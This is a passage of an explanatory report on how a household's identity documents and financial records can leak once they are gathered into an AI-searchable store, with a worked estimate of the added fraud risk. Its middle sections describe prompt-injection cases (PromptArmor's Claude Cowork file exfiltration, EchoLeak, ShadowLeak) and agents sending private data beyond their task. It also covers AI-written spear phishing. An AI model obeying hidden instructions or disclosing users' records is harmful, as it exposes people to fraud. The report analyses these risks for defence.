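Even a perfect forgery of this kind has no passport chip and does not let the thief receive a code sent to the victim's phone, so forgeries work best against institutions that accept pictures. Forgeries made from the household's real scans are harder to spot because the number, name and date of birth match official records and only the image is false.

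A thief who persuades the victim to send the money may not need to forge anything, because the victim is the real customer and passes the bank's checks. The bank also has less reason to reverse a payment that its customer made, which avoids much of the difficulty that Florêncio and Herley described. The thief still needs an account to receive the money.

Personalised messages used to take a lot of work, which limited them to valuable targets. Fredrik Heiding and colleagues tested phishing emails on 101 volunteers in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024). Twelve percent of those who received an ordinary phishing email clicked on its link. When human experts researched the recipients and wrote the emails, 54 percent clicked, and the rate was the same when an AI system did this work without human help. The study measured clicks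 rather than financial losses, but it suggests that AI can match experts at getting people to click, with a small fraction of the labour.

Heiding's system had only public information. The household's folder would give a thief the name of the mortgage lender, the exact monthly payment and the date it leaves the account. Speaking no English is also less of an obstacle than it was, because software can write a thief's messages and, increasingly, do the talking on calls.

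A thief on the phone can use retrieval too. A bank employee who asks about a standing order expects an answer within seconds, and a model connected to the folder can search 168 monthly statements that quickly, which no person could do. Retrieval can also help a thief who is posing as the bank when a suspicious customer asks the caller to prove it by naming a recent payment. Old statements would not help much with that question, but a live connection to the customer's mailbox or bank account might supply the answer before the customer hung up.

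## How records can get out of an AI-searchable store

Most of the routes by which a thief can get a household's records are older than language models, and an assistant mainly changes how much the thief gets through them. An assistant also adds two routes, which are its own mistakes and instructions hidden in a document or message. The table shows the most that each route could expose in each of the four set-ups, however unlikely that is.

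| Route | Scattered records | Searchable folder | Read-only assistant | Acting assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen login or session | The files in one account | Everything | Everything, plus past conversations | The same, plus incoming mail and the power to send |
| Infostealer | The files on one device | Everything, if the device can open the folder | The same, plus past conversations | The same, plus linked accounts |
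| Breach or long retention at a provider | Whatever each mail or photo company holds | Everything, if the folder is in the cloud | The same, plus prompts and memories at the AI company | The same, plus copies wherever it sent files |
| Shared links and broad permissions | Single files | The whole folder | The whole folder | The folder and every linked app |
| Relative, colleague or partner | What they can find | Everything, by keyword | Everything, by asking | The same, plus acting as the owner |
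| Assistant's own mistakes | None | None | Details shown to someone else using the account | Details sent to the wrong person |
| Hidden instructions | None | None | False answers, unless there is an overlooked way out | Everything it can read |

### Stolen logins and sessions

Suppose a thief gets the password to one adult's email account. If the household's records are scattered, the thief can take whatever that adult happened to send or receive, perhaps a passport photo and a few payslips. If the same password opens a cloud drive that holds the searchable folder, the thief gets all 600 documents. This difference comes from putting the files in one place, so it would exist without any language model.

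The same thing happens to organisations on a much larger scale. In June 2026 the security company Truffle Security reported that it had searched every public dataset on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data, and found 221,303 passwords and access keys that still worked. According to *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026), one of them gave access to 393 gigabytes of personal data on an estimated 3.7 percent of the world's population. That is a little over one kilobyte, or a few lines of text, for each of around 300 million people. The household's folder holds far more about each of its three people.

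An assistant gives thieves one more account to attack. If a household protects its mailbox well but links it to an AI account with an old, reused password, a thief who has that password can read the mail.

After a login, the website gives the browser a session token, a small file that keeps the user signed in. A thief who copies the token can often skip both the password and the code sent to the user's phone. *From Stealers to Systems* (Boyton and Sancho) describes criminals moving from passwords to session tokens because extra login checks have made stolen passwords less useful. AI accounts have sessions too, and *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Hijack a Victim’s Session* (Ofonagoro, September 2026) reported a flaw of this kind.

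If a thief signs in to the account, the owner might get an email about the new sign-in or notice an unfamiliar device in the account settings. A stolen session may produce neither sign, because the service treats it as the owner's existing login. The thief's questions to the assistant may also stay in the conversation history, though a careful thief would delete them.

### Infostealers

Infostealers supply many of these stolen sessions. Boyton and Sancho, of the security company Trend Micro, studied a group called the CLR Team, which let other criminals use its malware in return for 15 percent of the proceeds. More than 150 people joined and collected over 30,000 packages of stolen data in six months. The countries with the most victims were roughly those with the most people online, which suggests that the group infected whoever it could rather than targeting rich or well-known households.

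Keeping the folder on a home computer instead of a cloud drive does not help much against an infostealer, because the malware can usually open whatever the user can open. If the computer is still logged in to an assistant, the thief can also reach records that were never on that computer, such as files in a partner's linked drive. Criminals also use AI to sort what they collect, so being one of many victims offers less protection than it once did.

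Most victims notice nothing on the day their records get out. They tend to find out later, from signs such as a login from another country or a password that has stopped working.

### Breaches and retention at providers

Anything a company keeps can leak from it. This was true of cloud drives and of firms like IDScan, and a cloud-based assistant adds at least one more company that records could leak from. It may add several, since some services pass their customers' questions to models that other companies run.

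*Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) describes how the security researcher HD Moore tested what happens to secrets in AI prompts. From July to November 2026, Moore's team sent around two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained a different fake secret, such as a password to a server Moore controlled, and went to only one provider, so any attempt to use the secret showed where it had leaked. Moore found that intruders had broken into three providers without the companies knowing, that resellers had kept logs of prompts, and that some services ignored privacy settings.

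This is stronger evidence than a laboratory attack because real outsiders had access, although they got only bait. It may understate the problem for identity documents. A thief who finds a password will often try it, which reveals the leak. Taking a passport number from the same prompt would trigger no alert, and the thief could wait years before using it.

Running the AI system at home keeps records away from an AI company but can expose them to the internet. Paganini (2026), in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*, reports that researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 AI endpoints (addresses where other programs can send requests to an AI system) open to the internet. Only 2 percent had a basic web login. Some of the others may have had a different kind of protection or held nothing private. Still, a bookkeeper who sets up an assistant at home and wants to use it from a phone could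 easily leave it open to the internet without protection.

When a provider is breached, the owner of the records normally finds out from the provider, if the provider notices. IDScan said intruders had access for five months. A household that keeps its records on its own server has no provider to notify it of a breach.

### Copies that outlast the original

A breach exposes whatever the company or device still holds, which may include records the household thinks it deleted. Search indexes, conversation histories, saved memories and text extracted from images can all remain after the original file is deleted.

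Microsoft's Recall feature takes pictures of a Windows user's screen every few seconds so that the user can search for things they saw earlier. Privacy International's *Your future AI Assistant still needs to earn your trust* (2025) summarises two analyses of it. In the first version, the database kept emails and messages after the user had deleted them from the original app. Microsoft then made the feature optional and encrypted the database. When the researcher Kevin Beaumont tested the new version in April 2025, it still captured disappearing messages and did not reliably filter out details such as card numbers.

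Saved memories are harder to inspect. Many assistants now store facts from conversations to use in later answers. Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, invented two people with 83 personal details each and had them chat with five assistants in June and July 2026. In the ordinary chats, where the invented people never asked the assistant to remember anything, ChatGPT stored 67 of the 83 details, but the memory page that a user can open showed 33. Copilot stored 33 and Gemini 28, and neither showed the user any of them. Claude stored the fewest, 26, but these included every financial detail.

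The researchers then deleted all chats and memories, waited 48 hours and asked again. On average across the tests, ChatGPT still gave the right detail in 17.8 percent of answers, the companion app Replika in 15.4 percent, Copilot in 10.4 percent, Gemini in 3.7 percent and Claude in 2.1 percent. The assistants reproduced identifying numbers much less often than life events or locations. The study used only two invented people and free accounts, and some data may have disappeared after the 48 hours. Even so, anyone who asks an assistant about a tax return is safer assuming that the salary and employer will stay in the account after the file is deleted.

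### Shared links, permissions and other people

People overshared files long before AI. A link sent to a mortgage broker in 2019 may still work, and it may open the whole folder instead of one statement. Anyone with the link used to have to guess which files were worth opening, but if an AI assistant is connected to the folder, they may be able to ask it to find the records they want.

Assistants also request broad permissions. In August 2026 OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT on a Mac search, summarise and send text messages. It requires several permissions, including Full Disk Access, which covers much more than messages. OpenAI says that the plugin reads messages only when a user's request calls for them and does not upload or index the message history. However, Sataua (2026) reports in *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts* that if the user saves the ChatGPT conversation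 in the cloud, the messages quoted in it are saved there too and may contribute to ChatGPT's saved memories.

When someone lets an AI system search their messages, the other people in those conversations have not agreed to it and receive no notice. If a grandparent once texted that person a photo of a passport, the message becomes searchable too. Splunk, a security software company, says that in a group chat, one member's assistant may process what everyone wrote.

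Relatives, colleagues and former partners can search the records without technical skill if they know the password or share the device. This is easier than going through a filing cabinet, because an assistant can find a document quickly even if they don't know where to look. Beaumont found that Recall required a fingerprint or face scan only during set-up and accepted a PIN afterwards, which a partner may well know. People who share an AI account may also see facts from each other's conversations.

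This route leaves few signs, because the login comes from the usual device in the usual place. The conversation history may be the only record of what the other person asked. Most services list shared links and permissions on a settings page, but the owner has to check it.

### The assistant's own mistakes

An assistant that can act for its user can disclose records even when no thief is involved. Suppose a letting agent asks one of the adults for proof of income, and the adult tells the assistant to deal with it. A recent payslip would be enough, but the assistant might attach the full tax return, which also contains the other adult's and the child's tax numbers.

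In *PiSAs* (2026), a test of assistants shared by several people, private details that seemed relevant to the task leaked much more often than unrelated personal information. This suggests that such leaks are the hardest to prevent. For example, an assistant asked for proof of income is more likely to include a tax return than a medical letter.

*Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested 15 assistants that operate a computer for the user. Each received 117 everyday tasks with no attacker, such as sending a colleague the office supplies from a shopping list that also contained personal items. On average, the assistants disclosed something they should have left out in 67.9 percent of the tasks. The rate ranged from 13.7 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 to 98.3 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also the best at including the information the task called for, so a household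 cannot assume that a more capable assistant will disclose less.

These rates are much too high to use as estimates for ordinary life, because the researchers built the tasks by searching for ones that made other models leak. They treat the results as a ranking of assistants rather than a forecast. Some of the failures are also debatable. In one run, the user asked Claude Opus 4.7 to send a colleague the remaining items on a to-do list, and it sent all twelve, including those about the vet and the plumber. A human helper might have checked first, or might have done the same.

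Jarin and colleagues tested whether saved memories could end up in email, using only Gemini because the other assistants did not send messages on their own. With prompts designed to draw out the memories, Gemini included stored details in 31.9 percent of cases, although nobody had mentioned them in that conversation. Over the whole test, 59 of the 83 details reached an outside recipient at least once, including a home address and a mother's maiden name, which some institutions still use as a security question. For identifiers such as phone and passport numbers, the rate was about 10 percent.

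Such mistakes have also happened outside tests. In September 2026, *AI models are sharing sensitive data from tech companies* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that AI agents had left screenshots containing companies' sensitive data where anyone could find them. Two months later, *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) described a coding assistant that could not find its settings file, collected the computer's stored variables instead and exposed working passwords. Such exposures become thefts only if someone finds the material and takes it.

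The owner can usually see this kind of leak, because the message is in the sent folder or the upload is in the assistant's activity list, but people who hand over a task to save time are unlikely to check.

### Hidden instructions

Developers train models to follow the user's instructions and to treat retrieved documents as information. But both arrive in the same prompt, and this training is not fully reliable, so an assistant may follow instructions in a stranger's message as if the user had typed them.

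Records can get out this way only if three conditions hold together:

- The assistant can read private data, such as the household's tax returns.
- It also reads untrusted content, meaning text that a stranger could have written, such as an incoming email, a web page or a PDF from an unknown sender.
- It has some way to send data out.

An AI system can leak records when it has access to private data, reads content that an attacker could have written, and can send information out. Programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". If any one of the three is missing, an attacker cannot use hidden instructions to get the records out, although the instructions may still do other damage.

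Scattered records and a searchable folder include nothing that can act on hidden text. The read-only assistant meets the first condition, access to private records, and partly meets the second, exposure to text from strangers, because strangers sent some of the PDFs in the folder. It should not meet the third, a way to send data out. If so, hidden text in a saved invoice might make the assistant quote the wrong account number for a payment, but could not make it send the passports anywhere. The acting assistant meets all three conditions.

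The third condition, a way for records to leave, takes care to check because it can be met without an email tool. Opening a web page or loading a picture also sends a request to another computer, and that request can carry information. A product that seems only to answer questions may therefore still be able to leak records.

The consequences of an attack also depend on which tools the AI system can use. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch*, an attack on a chatbot exposes one conversation, but the same attack on an assistant that can use tools can take files, send messages as the user and schedule itself to run again.

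Sometimes a stranger can get private records by openly asking for them. For *Agents of Chaos* (2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break experimental assistants that had their own email accounts. One assistant managed the mailbox of a fictional man whose messages included a Social Security number. When someone other than the owner asked for the number, the assistant refused. When a non-owner asked for the whole email, it sent everything, including the number, a bank account and medical details. The software was at an early stage, and the researchers set out to show that such failures were possible, not how often they happened. In a laboratory study, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues recovered full Social Security numbers from an assistant that never disclosed them when asked directly (*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, 2026).

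### Documented flaws in real products

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office and email programs, became public in June 2025. The security company Aim Security found that an outsider could obtain an organisation's internal data through Copilot without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's vulnerability database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft fixed the flaw before the disclosure and knew of no customers attacked this way. The case study *EchoLeak* (2025) also records no attacks outside the research.

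The case closest to the household's situation came in January 2026, when the security company PromptArmor showed that hidden instructions could make Claude Cowork send a user's files to an outsider. Anthropic had released Cowork, an assistant that works with files on the user's computer, two days earlier. The file in the demonstration held financial figures and parts of Social Security numbers. PromptArmor first used Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, but a separate test with the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 also succeeded and exposed customer records.

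PromptArmor said that Anthropic had acknowledged the same flaw in its programming assistant, Claude Code, in October 2025 but had not fixed it, according to Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic's Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026). Anthropic had told users to avoid giving the assistant access to sensitive local files, which is reasonable advice but rules out what the household wants. Apostol (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* that by 16 January the company was rolling out updates to restrict file access. Willison (2026) noted in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that Cowork already limited which websites it could contact, but that the researchers had found a way around the limit.

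More flaws were reported in 2026. In June, Okemwa's *Attackers tricked Copilot into leaking sensitive data through Bing* (2026) described one that exposed companies' files and login codes. Login codes are especially useful to thieves because they can open accounts that the assistant cannot reach. In August, the security firm Varonis disclosed another Copilot flaw, CoSnitch, which Microsoft patched, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot*. The same month, a researcher showed that Elon Musk's Grok could leak users' chats and personal information. That flaw still worked in August although the researcher's side had reported it in June, according to SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026). On 5 December, Fadilpašić's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026) described three more attacks on Copilot, together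 called ReLeak. The headline's reference to a "campaign" against victims is not enough to establish that anyone lost data.

Apart from ReLeak, whose status is unclear, these are flaws that researchers found or demonstrated, not thefts of anyone's passport or tax return. The known thefts happened in older ways, such as through infostealers and the breach at IDScan. For households today, a stolen session is therefore a better-documented danger than a hidden instruction. But Copilot's record since EchoLeak suggests that fixing one flaw does not remove the underlying weakness, and criminals can read the public reports of these flaws.

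A real theft by this route might also go unnoticed. In a demonstration called ShadowLeak, researchers took data from a Gmail inbox through ChatGPT's research tool, and the attack succeeded every time in their controlled tests. The data left from the AI company's computers, so the user's browser and the security software on their device might not have recorded it. The mailbox owner would have seen an ordinary email arrive and an assistant finish its task.

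## A worked comparison of the risk before and after AI

Some of the numbers needed to compare the household's four set-ups are available, and the rest are guesses. Combining them gives a rough estimate of how much risk an AI assistant adds and shows which guesses the estimate depends on.

### The formula

For each route into the records, multiply the yearly chance that someone gets in by the chance that they then misuse what they find. Add up the routes, then multiply by the loss:

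risk = (*p*₁*m*₁ + *p*₂*m*₂ + …) × *L* × (1 − *e*)

- *p* is the yearly chance that someone reaches the records by one route, such as a stolen login.
- *m* is the chance that this person goes on to commit fraud with them.
- *L* is the average loss per fraud, in dollars.
- *e* is the share of that loss that would have happened anyway, because thieves could have done the same harm with data from elsewhere.

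Added risk is the result for one set-up minus the result for another. With a 3 percent chance of a stolen login, a 5 percent chance of misuse, a $1,000 loss and an *e* of 20 percent, a set-up's result is 0.03 × 0.05 × $1,000 × 0.8, or $1.20 a year.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI use the same structure for cyberattacks in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They multiply how often attacks start by the chance that they succeed and by the harm they do. They first estimate the risk without AI and then what AI adds, using a range for each input instead of a single number.

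### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Added risk is the household version of what AI researchers call marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework for assessing the marginal risk of AI models that anyone can download. People were arguing that such models were dangerous because they could supply harmful information, some of which was already on the internet. Under the framework, analysts identify the threat, describe the existing risk and the existing defences, and only then look for evidence that the models made things worse. They then ask how easily new defences could respond and state the uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete.

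*Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) applies the idea to search and recommends comparing AI search with the web search people already use. The equivalent for the household is to compare AI search with its searchable folder, if it has one.

The choice of baseline can greatly change the estimate of added risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that AI developers use different baselines, including one another's models. A household can make a similar mistake by comparing each new product only with the last one, since each increase in risk may look small while the total keeps growing.

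### How often someone gets in

Nobody measures how often thieves reach household document stores, but surveys do cover account misuse. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Prevalence of Identity Theft in the United States* gives a rate of 2.1 percent of people a year for email and social media accounts combined. Social media accounts rarely hold tax returns, so the rate for accounts that hold personal documents is probably lower. The UK's Office for National Statistics estimates 689,000 incidents of unauthorised access to personal information in England and Wales in the year to June 2026, or about 1.4 for every 100 adults.

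*Identity theft and societal acceptability of electronic identity in Europe* (2024) gives a higher figure. In its survey, 25 percent of respondents had experienced misuse or attempted misuse of an online account in the past three years, and 42 percent of those cases involved private email. That comes to about 3.5 percent of people a year, including failed attempts. Google found a lower rate of manual hijacking in the early 2010s, about 0.3 percent a year. For two adults, these sources suggest a low value of 0.6 percent a year, a middle value of 3 percent and a high value of 7 percent.

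For infostealers, the best available figures are counts of infected devices. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) counted 7.4 million worldwide in the first half of 2026, or about 15 million a year at that rate. If 1.5 billion computers are in use, that is 1 percent of them, and a household with two computers would have about a 2 percent chance of an infection each year. Flashpoint's *2025 Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) counted over 23 million devices, which would raise the household's chance to 3 percent. The firmest count is in Shadowserver's *StealC Historical Bot Infection Special Report* (2026), which used data from Dutch police to identify 384,781 devices infected by a single infostealer, StealC, in just under a year. StealC alone would give the household a 0.05 percent chance.

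Phones also hold scanned documents, but there is even less evidence about the risk to phones. Smalley (2026), in *Cybercriminals are increasingly infecting regular people with spyware*, reports that the security firm iVerify found 1.07 infections per 1,000 spyware scans run by consumers. The calculation leaves phones out because this is a rate per scan rather than per year, and because people who run a free spyware check may already suspect a problem.

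The risk from hidden instructions is harder still to estimate. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and found instructions aimed at AI systems on 9,676 pages, or about eight in a million. They then asked 13 models to summarise such pages. The models obeyed the instructions up to 8 percent of the time when they received plain text, and between 0.2 and 1.1 percent of the time when the page's structure was kept. An assistant that read 10,000 pages a year would therefore have about an 8 percent chance of reading one of these instructions. If it obeyed 1 percent of the time, its chance of obeying one that year would be about 0.08 percent.

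That figure is too high for theft on the web, since many of the instructions were meant to protect a site's content, detect bots or promote something. It may be far too low for email, which the study did not cover, because a criminal can send a message straight to the household. If one hostile email arrived each week and the AI obeyed one in a thousand, the yearly chance would be about 5 percent.

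The calculation omits mass breaches at cloud and AI companies. Misuse rates in the large breaches researchers have studied were about 0.1 percent or lower, so even a 1 percent yearly chance of such a breach would add only about one fraud per 100,000 households a year.

### What happens next

The chance of misuse after a break-in is mostly guesswork. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Attacker Activity in Compromised Enterprise Accounts* (2020) examined 159 hijacked work accounts and found that in 78 percent of them, intruders opened only email, not other services such as cloud files. If the same were true of home accounts, about 22 percent of intruders would look beyond the mailbox. If a quarter of those used the documents to commit fraud, the chance of misuse for the searchable folder would be about 5 percent. The chance should be lower for scattered records, because the intruder finds only some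 of them. It should be higher with an assistant, though how much higher is unknown, because the assistant makes useful records quicker to find, and one that can take actions can also read codes and recent messages.

The size of the loss is better supported by evidence. In Harrell and Thompson's survey, thieves got something from 29 percent of new-account victims, and the mean amount they took was $3,430. That is an average of about $1,000 across all new-account victims. The same calculation gives about $500 per victim for other misuse of personal information, such as false tax returns. These amounts count the money thieves took, most of which the victims did not have to pay themselves.

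### Correcting for records already exposed

Criminals probably already have much of the household's information. *Pwned* (Cor and Sood, 2018) linked the email addresses of 5,000 Americans to 14,979 known breaches, an average of three each, which is a lower bound. In 2021, 12 percent of Americans aged 16 or over had learned in the past year that an organisation holding their details had suffered a breach, according to NCJA. Infostealer malware has exposed more since then. *124M Passwords Exposed as Infostealer Malware Hits Millions of Devices* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that the breach-checking site Have I Been Pwned added 56 million email addresses and 124 million passwords from infostealer logs in June 2026.

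A stolen folder can raise a household's risk of identity theft even if another copy of its records has already been stolen, because most stolen records go unused. A thief who has just opened the household's folder is much more likely to use its contents than a stranger browsing millions of names.

The correction should be larger for someone already targeting this particular family, such as a former partner, because that person could buy a licence number elsewhere. It should be smaller for recent payments and appointments, which old breaches do not contain. The correction also depends on whose losses count. If a thief robs this household instead of another, the household is worse off but the national total is the same. Someone judging a product with millions of users should therefore use a higher *e* than a family deciding about its own records.

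### The household's results

The "low" column in the table means low risk, so it has the largest correction. The percentages in the first five rows are the yearly chances that someone gets in, and the next four rows give the chances of misuse once they have. For simplicity, the chance of misuse is the same for every route within a set-up.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
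| Stolen login or session | 0.6% | 3% | 7% | Surveys and Google data |
| Infostealer | 0.05% | 2% | 3% | Infection counts, assumed number of computers |
| Relative, colleague or shared link | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | Assumption |
| Assistant's own login (both assistants) | 0.05% | 0.5% | 2% | Assumption |
| Hidden instructions or a mistake (acting assistant) | 0.01% | 0.1% | 5% | Assumption, partly from web data |
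| Misuse, scattered records | 0.5% | 2% | 5% | Assumption |
| Misuse, searchable folder | 1% | 5% | 15% | Assumption, partly from hijacked work accounts |
| Misuse, read-only assistant | 1% | 6% | 20% | Assumption |
| Misuse, acting assistant | 1% | 8% | 30% | Assumption |
| Loss that would have happened anyway (*e*) | 50% | 20% | 0% | Assumption |
| Loss per fraud (*L*) | $500 | $1,000 | $3,400 | US government survey |

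For the searchable folder in the middle column, the chances of getting in add up to 5.5 percent. Multiplying that by 5 percent, $1,000 and 0.8 gives $2.20 a year. The other results come from the same calculation.

| Set-up | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered records | $0.01 | $0.88 | $20 |
| Searchable folder | $0.02 | $2.20 | $61 |
| Read-only assistant | $0.02 | $2.88 | $95 |
| Acting assistant | $0.02 | $3.90 | $194 |

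With the middle values, gathering the records adds $1.32 a year, the read-only assistant adds $0.68 and the power to act adds $1.02. With the low values, gathering again adds the most, about a cent. With the high values, the power to act adds the most, at $99, compared with $41 for gathering and $34 for the read-only assistant. The read-only assistant, which is the step that introduces the language model, adds the least with both the middle and high values.

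The middle values seem plausible compared with national data. They imply that a household with scattered records has a 0.11 percent chance a year of fraud that starts from its own files. Nationally, two adults together have about a 2.8 percent chance a year (1.4 percent each) of the kinds of identity theft that documents mainly support, from any source, so the household's own files would account for about one case in 25. The high values for the acting assistant imply a 5.7 percent chance, about twice the national rate for two adults from all sources. They fit a badly protected household, or a future in which email attacks are routine, better than a typical family today.

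### Which inputs could reverse the order

The loss and the correction for existing exposure are the same for all four set-ups, so changing them changes the size of the results but not their ranking. The ranking depends on the chances of access and misuse, which include most of the guesses, so it is uncertain.

In the middle column, the power to act becomes the costliest step if the acting assistant raises the chance of misuse to 9 percent instead of 8, or if the chance of hidden instructions or a mistake is 0.6 percent instead of 0.1. One hostile message a year could cause the second change, at the obedience rates Khodayari and colleagues measured for pages with their structure kept. The read-only assistant would become the costliest step if it raised the chance of misuse to 7.5 percent instead of 6.

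Gathering records in one folder can make the household safer. Under the middle values assumed here, an intruder is two and a half times as likely to misuse a folder as scattered files, so the folder is safer if it cuts the chance of access by more than 60 percent. Moving everything from two mailboxes into one well-protected account might achieve this, but only if the family also deletes the old copies.

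### Rare, severe outcomes

With the middle values, moving from scattered records to an assistant that can act raises a household's expected loss by $3.02 a year. If time is worth $30 an hour, the assistant offsets this by saving the household about six minutes a year. Kapoor and colleagues note that their framework offers no way to weigh benefits against risks. An average is a poor way to do so because most households would lose nothing and a few would lose much more than $3.02.

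In the government survey, the mean amount taken from new-account victims who lost anything was more than three times the median of $1,000. For organisations, *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (2022) found a mean loss around 160 times the median and higher than 90 percent of all losses in the data. When losses are this skewed, the average can depend on a handful of cases, and for some types of event it may not stabilise however much data researchers collect. However, *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz, 2022) found a finite expected loss in complaints to France's Gendarmerie Nationale. A household's losses are in any case limited to what it has and what it can borrow.

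The worst case is better estimated separately. Suppose the household has $60,000 in savings, and one misuse in 100 ends with a thief using the household's records to talk an adult into sending all of it. Using the middle chances, and making no correction for old breaches because they do not contain last week's payments, this would happen to about one household in 90,000 a year with scattered records and one in 20,000 with an acting assistant. It would add $2.93 a year to the acting assistant's $3.90. A family might reasonably accept a one-in-20,000 risk of losing all its savings in exchange for a useful product, but that is a different decision from accepting an average cost of a few dollars a year.

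### An adviser with 500 clients

Suppose the store belongs instead to a small tax adviser with files on 500 clients. The Office for National Statistics reports that 19 percent of UK businesses were victims of at least one cybercrime in the past year. If a quarter of those crimes reached client files (an assumption), the yearly chance of a breach would be just under 5 percent, close to the household's middle value, so the same inputs can be used for both.

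A thief is unlikely to use all 500 identities, so suppose that each misuse affects 50 clients. The middle results are then 50 times the household's: $44 a year for scattered records, $110 for a searchable folder, $144 for a read-only assistant and $195 for an acting one. The figure for the acting assistant is only $0.39 per client. These figures are probably too low, because 500 tax returns are worth much more to a thief than one family's documents. If an intruder had a 25 percent chance of misusing them instead of 8 percent, the figure for the acting assistant would be $610 a year.

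The adviser's case differs from the household's because the losses arrive together. In most years nothing happens, but in about one year in 200, with the middle values, 50 clients suffer fraud at once and the thief takes $50,000. A thief who used every file could take $500,000. Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, found that breaches exposing ten times as many identities were only about five times as rare, so the largest breaches account for most of the stolen identities. An adviser who plans for the average breach will therefore be unprepared for the most damaging one. The estimate leaves out the cost of notifying clients and losing their business. The clients and their lenders bear most of the fraud losses, although the adviser gets the time saved by the assistant.

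### How these estimates mislead

The routes overlap. An infostealer often steals the login that a thief then uses, so the same theft can appear in both the survey of account misuse and the infection count. If every infostealer case were already in the survey figure, the middle results would fall by about a third, but the order of the steps would stay the same. Doubling the rate for two adults has a similar flaw if they share a computer, because one infection could expose both.

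The low and high columns exaggerate the range in another way. If each of four unrelated inputs had a one-in-ten chance of being as low as its low value, all four would be that low only once in 10,000 cases. Murray and colleagues avoid this problem by having a computer draw a random value for each input thousands of times and looking at the spread of results. But they still have to decide which inputs tend to be high or low together. A household that reuses passwords probably also clicks on more bad links and checks its bank statements less often, so several of its inputs would be high at once.

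The data don't support the precision that the decimal places in these results suggest. Unauthorised-access incidents in England and Wales rose by 29 percent in the year to June 2026, after the Office for National Statistics had reported a 36 percent fall for the year to March 2025. Help Net Security's *Agentic attack chains advance as infostealers flood criminal markets* gives 11.1 million infected machines for 2025, less than half of Flashpoint's earlier figure of over 23 million. Police action against Lumma, a leading infostealer, may explain part of the drop, but a household's risk is unlikely to have halved in a year. The cents are useful for checking the arithmetic, but for a decision, the $3.90 for an acting assistant means a few dollars a year, and it could easily be ten times higher or lower.

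## Choosing what to store, where, and what the assistant may do

A household can limit which records criminals could find and how they could reach them by deciding what to keep, what to lock away, where to store it and what the assistant may do. The order matters because each decision leaves less for the next one to protect.

### Keeping the fact instead of the document

Most questions people ask about their documents can be answered with one line of text. For example, checking whether a passport will still be valid in August doesn't require a scan of it. The household could keep a short list of each identity document's holder, type, expiry date and the location of the original. Those details are of little use to a thief. The passport and licence numbers can go in a password manager that the assistant cannot open.

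Some institutions need a copy of an identity document, but others ask for one without needing it. The Government of the Netherlands notes in *How do I prevent a copy of my ID being used* that the type of document and its number are often enough. Dutch law prohibits copying identity documents, with exceptions such as banks and employers, according to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Identity fraud and document expertise*. When a copy is necessary, the government recommends covering the photo, the signature and the national identification number, which also appears in the line of characters at the foot of the page. The holder should then write on the copy that it is a copy, who it is for and the date. The free phone app KopieID does this.

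A forger with image software could remove the writing on a marked copy, but could not recover a number the copy does not contain. Marked copies also limit the damage from an assistant's mistakes. If the only passport image it can find is marked for a letting agent last May, sending that image to the wrong person does less harm.

Once a scan is deleted, nobody can get at that copy, though indexes, old conversations and other organisations may still hold the same details. If the household kept only the last 12 months of bank statements and payslips, it would delete 288 of its 600 files and hardly change what a thief could do. Deleting nine files (three current passports, an expired one, two driving licences and three birth certificates) would limit a thief much more, but somebody would have to spend a few minutes scanning whenever a copy was needed. Before deleting older statements and payslips,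 the adults should check how long the tax office can ask for them.

### Finding forgotten files

Khan, Tran and colleagues (2021), in *Helping Users Automatically Find and Manage Sensitive, Expendable Files in Cloud Storage*, built a tool called Aletheia to help people find sensitive files they have forgotten. They showed 108 long-term users of Google Drive and Dropbox a total of 3,525 files from the users' own accounts. The owners said whether each file was sensitive, whether it was worth keeping, and whether to keep, delete or protect it.

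The owners considered 14 percent of the files sensitive, even though the researchers had picked files that seemed likely to be sensitive. Only 4 percent were both sensitive and not worth keeping, and the owners wanted to delete nine in ten of those. Searching file names for words such as "passport" or "tax" was a crude way to find sensitive files, since the owners considered only a quarter of the results sensitive.

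Aletheia correctly predicted the owner's decision for 79 percent of files, compared with 52 percent for a program that always answered "keep." An error rate of one in five is acceptable for suggestions but much too high for automatic deletion, and Khan and colleagues recommend that such tools ask the user to confirm.

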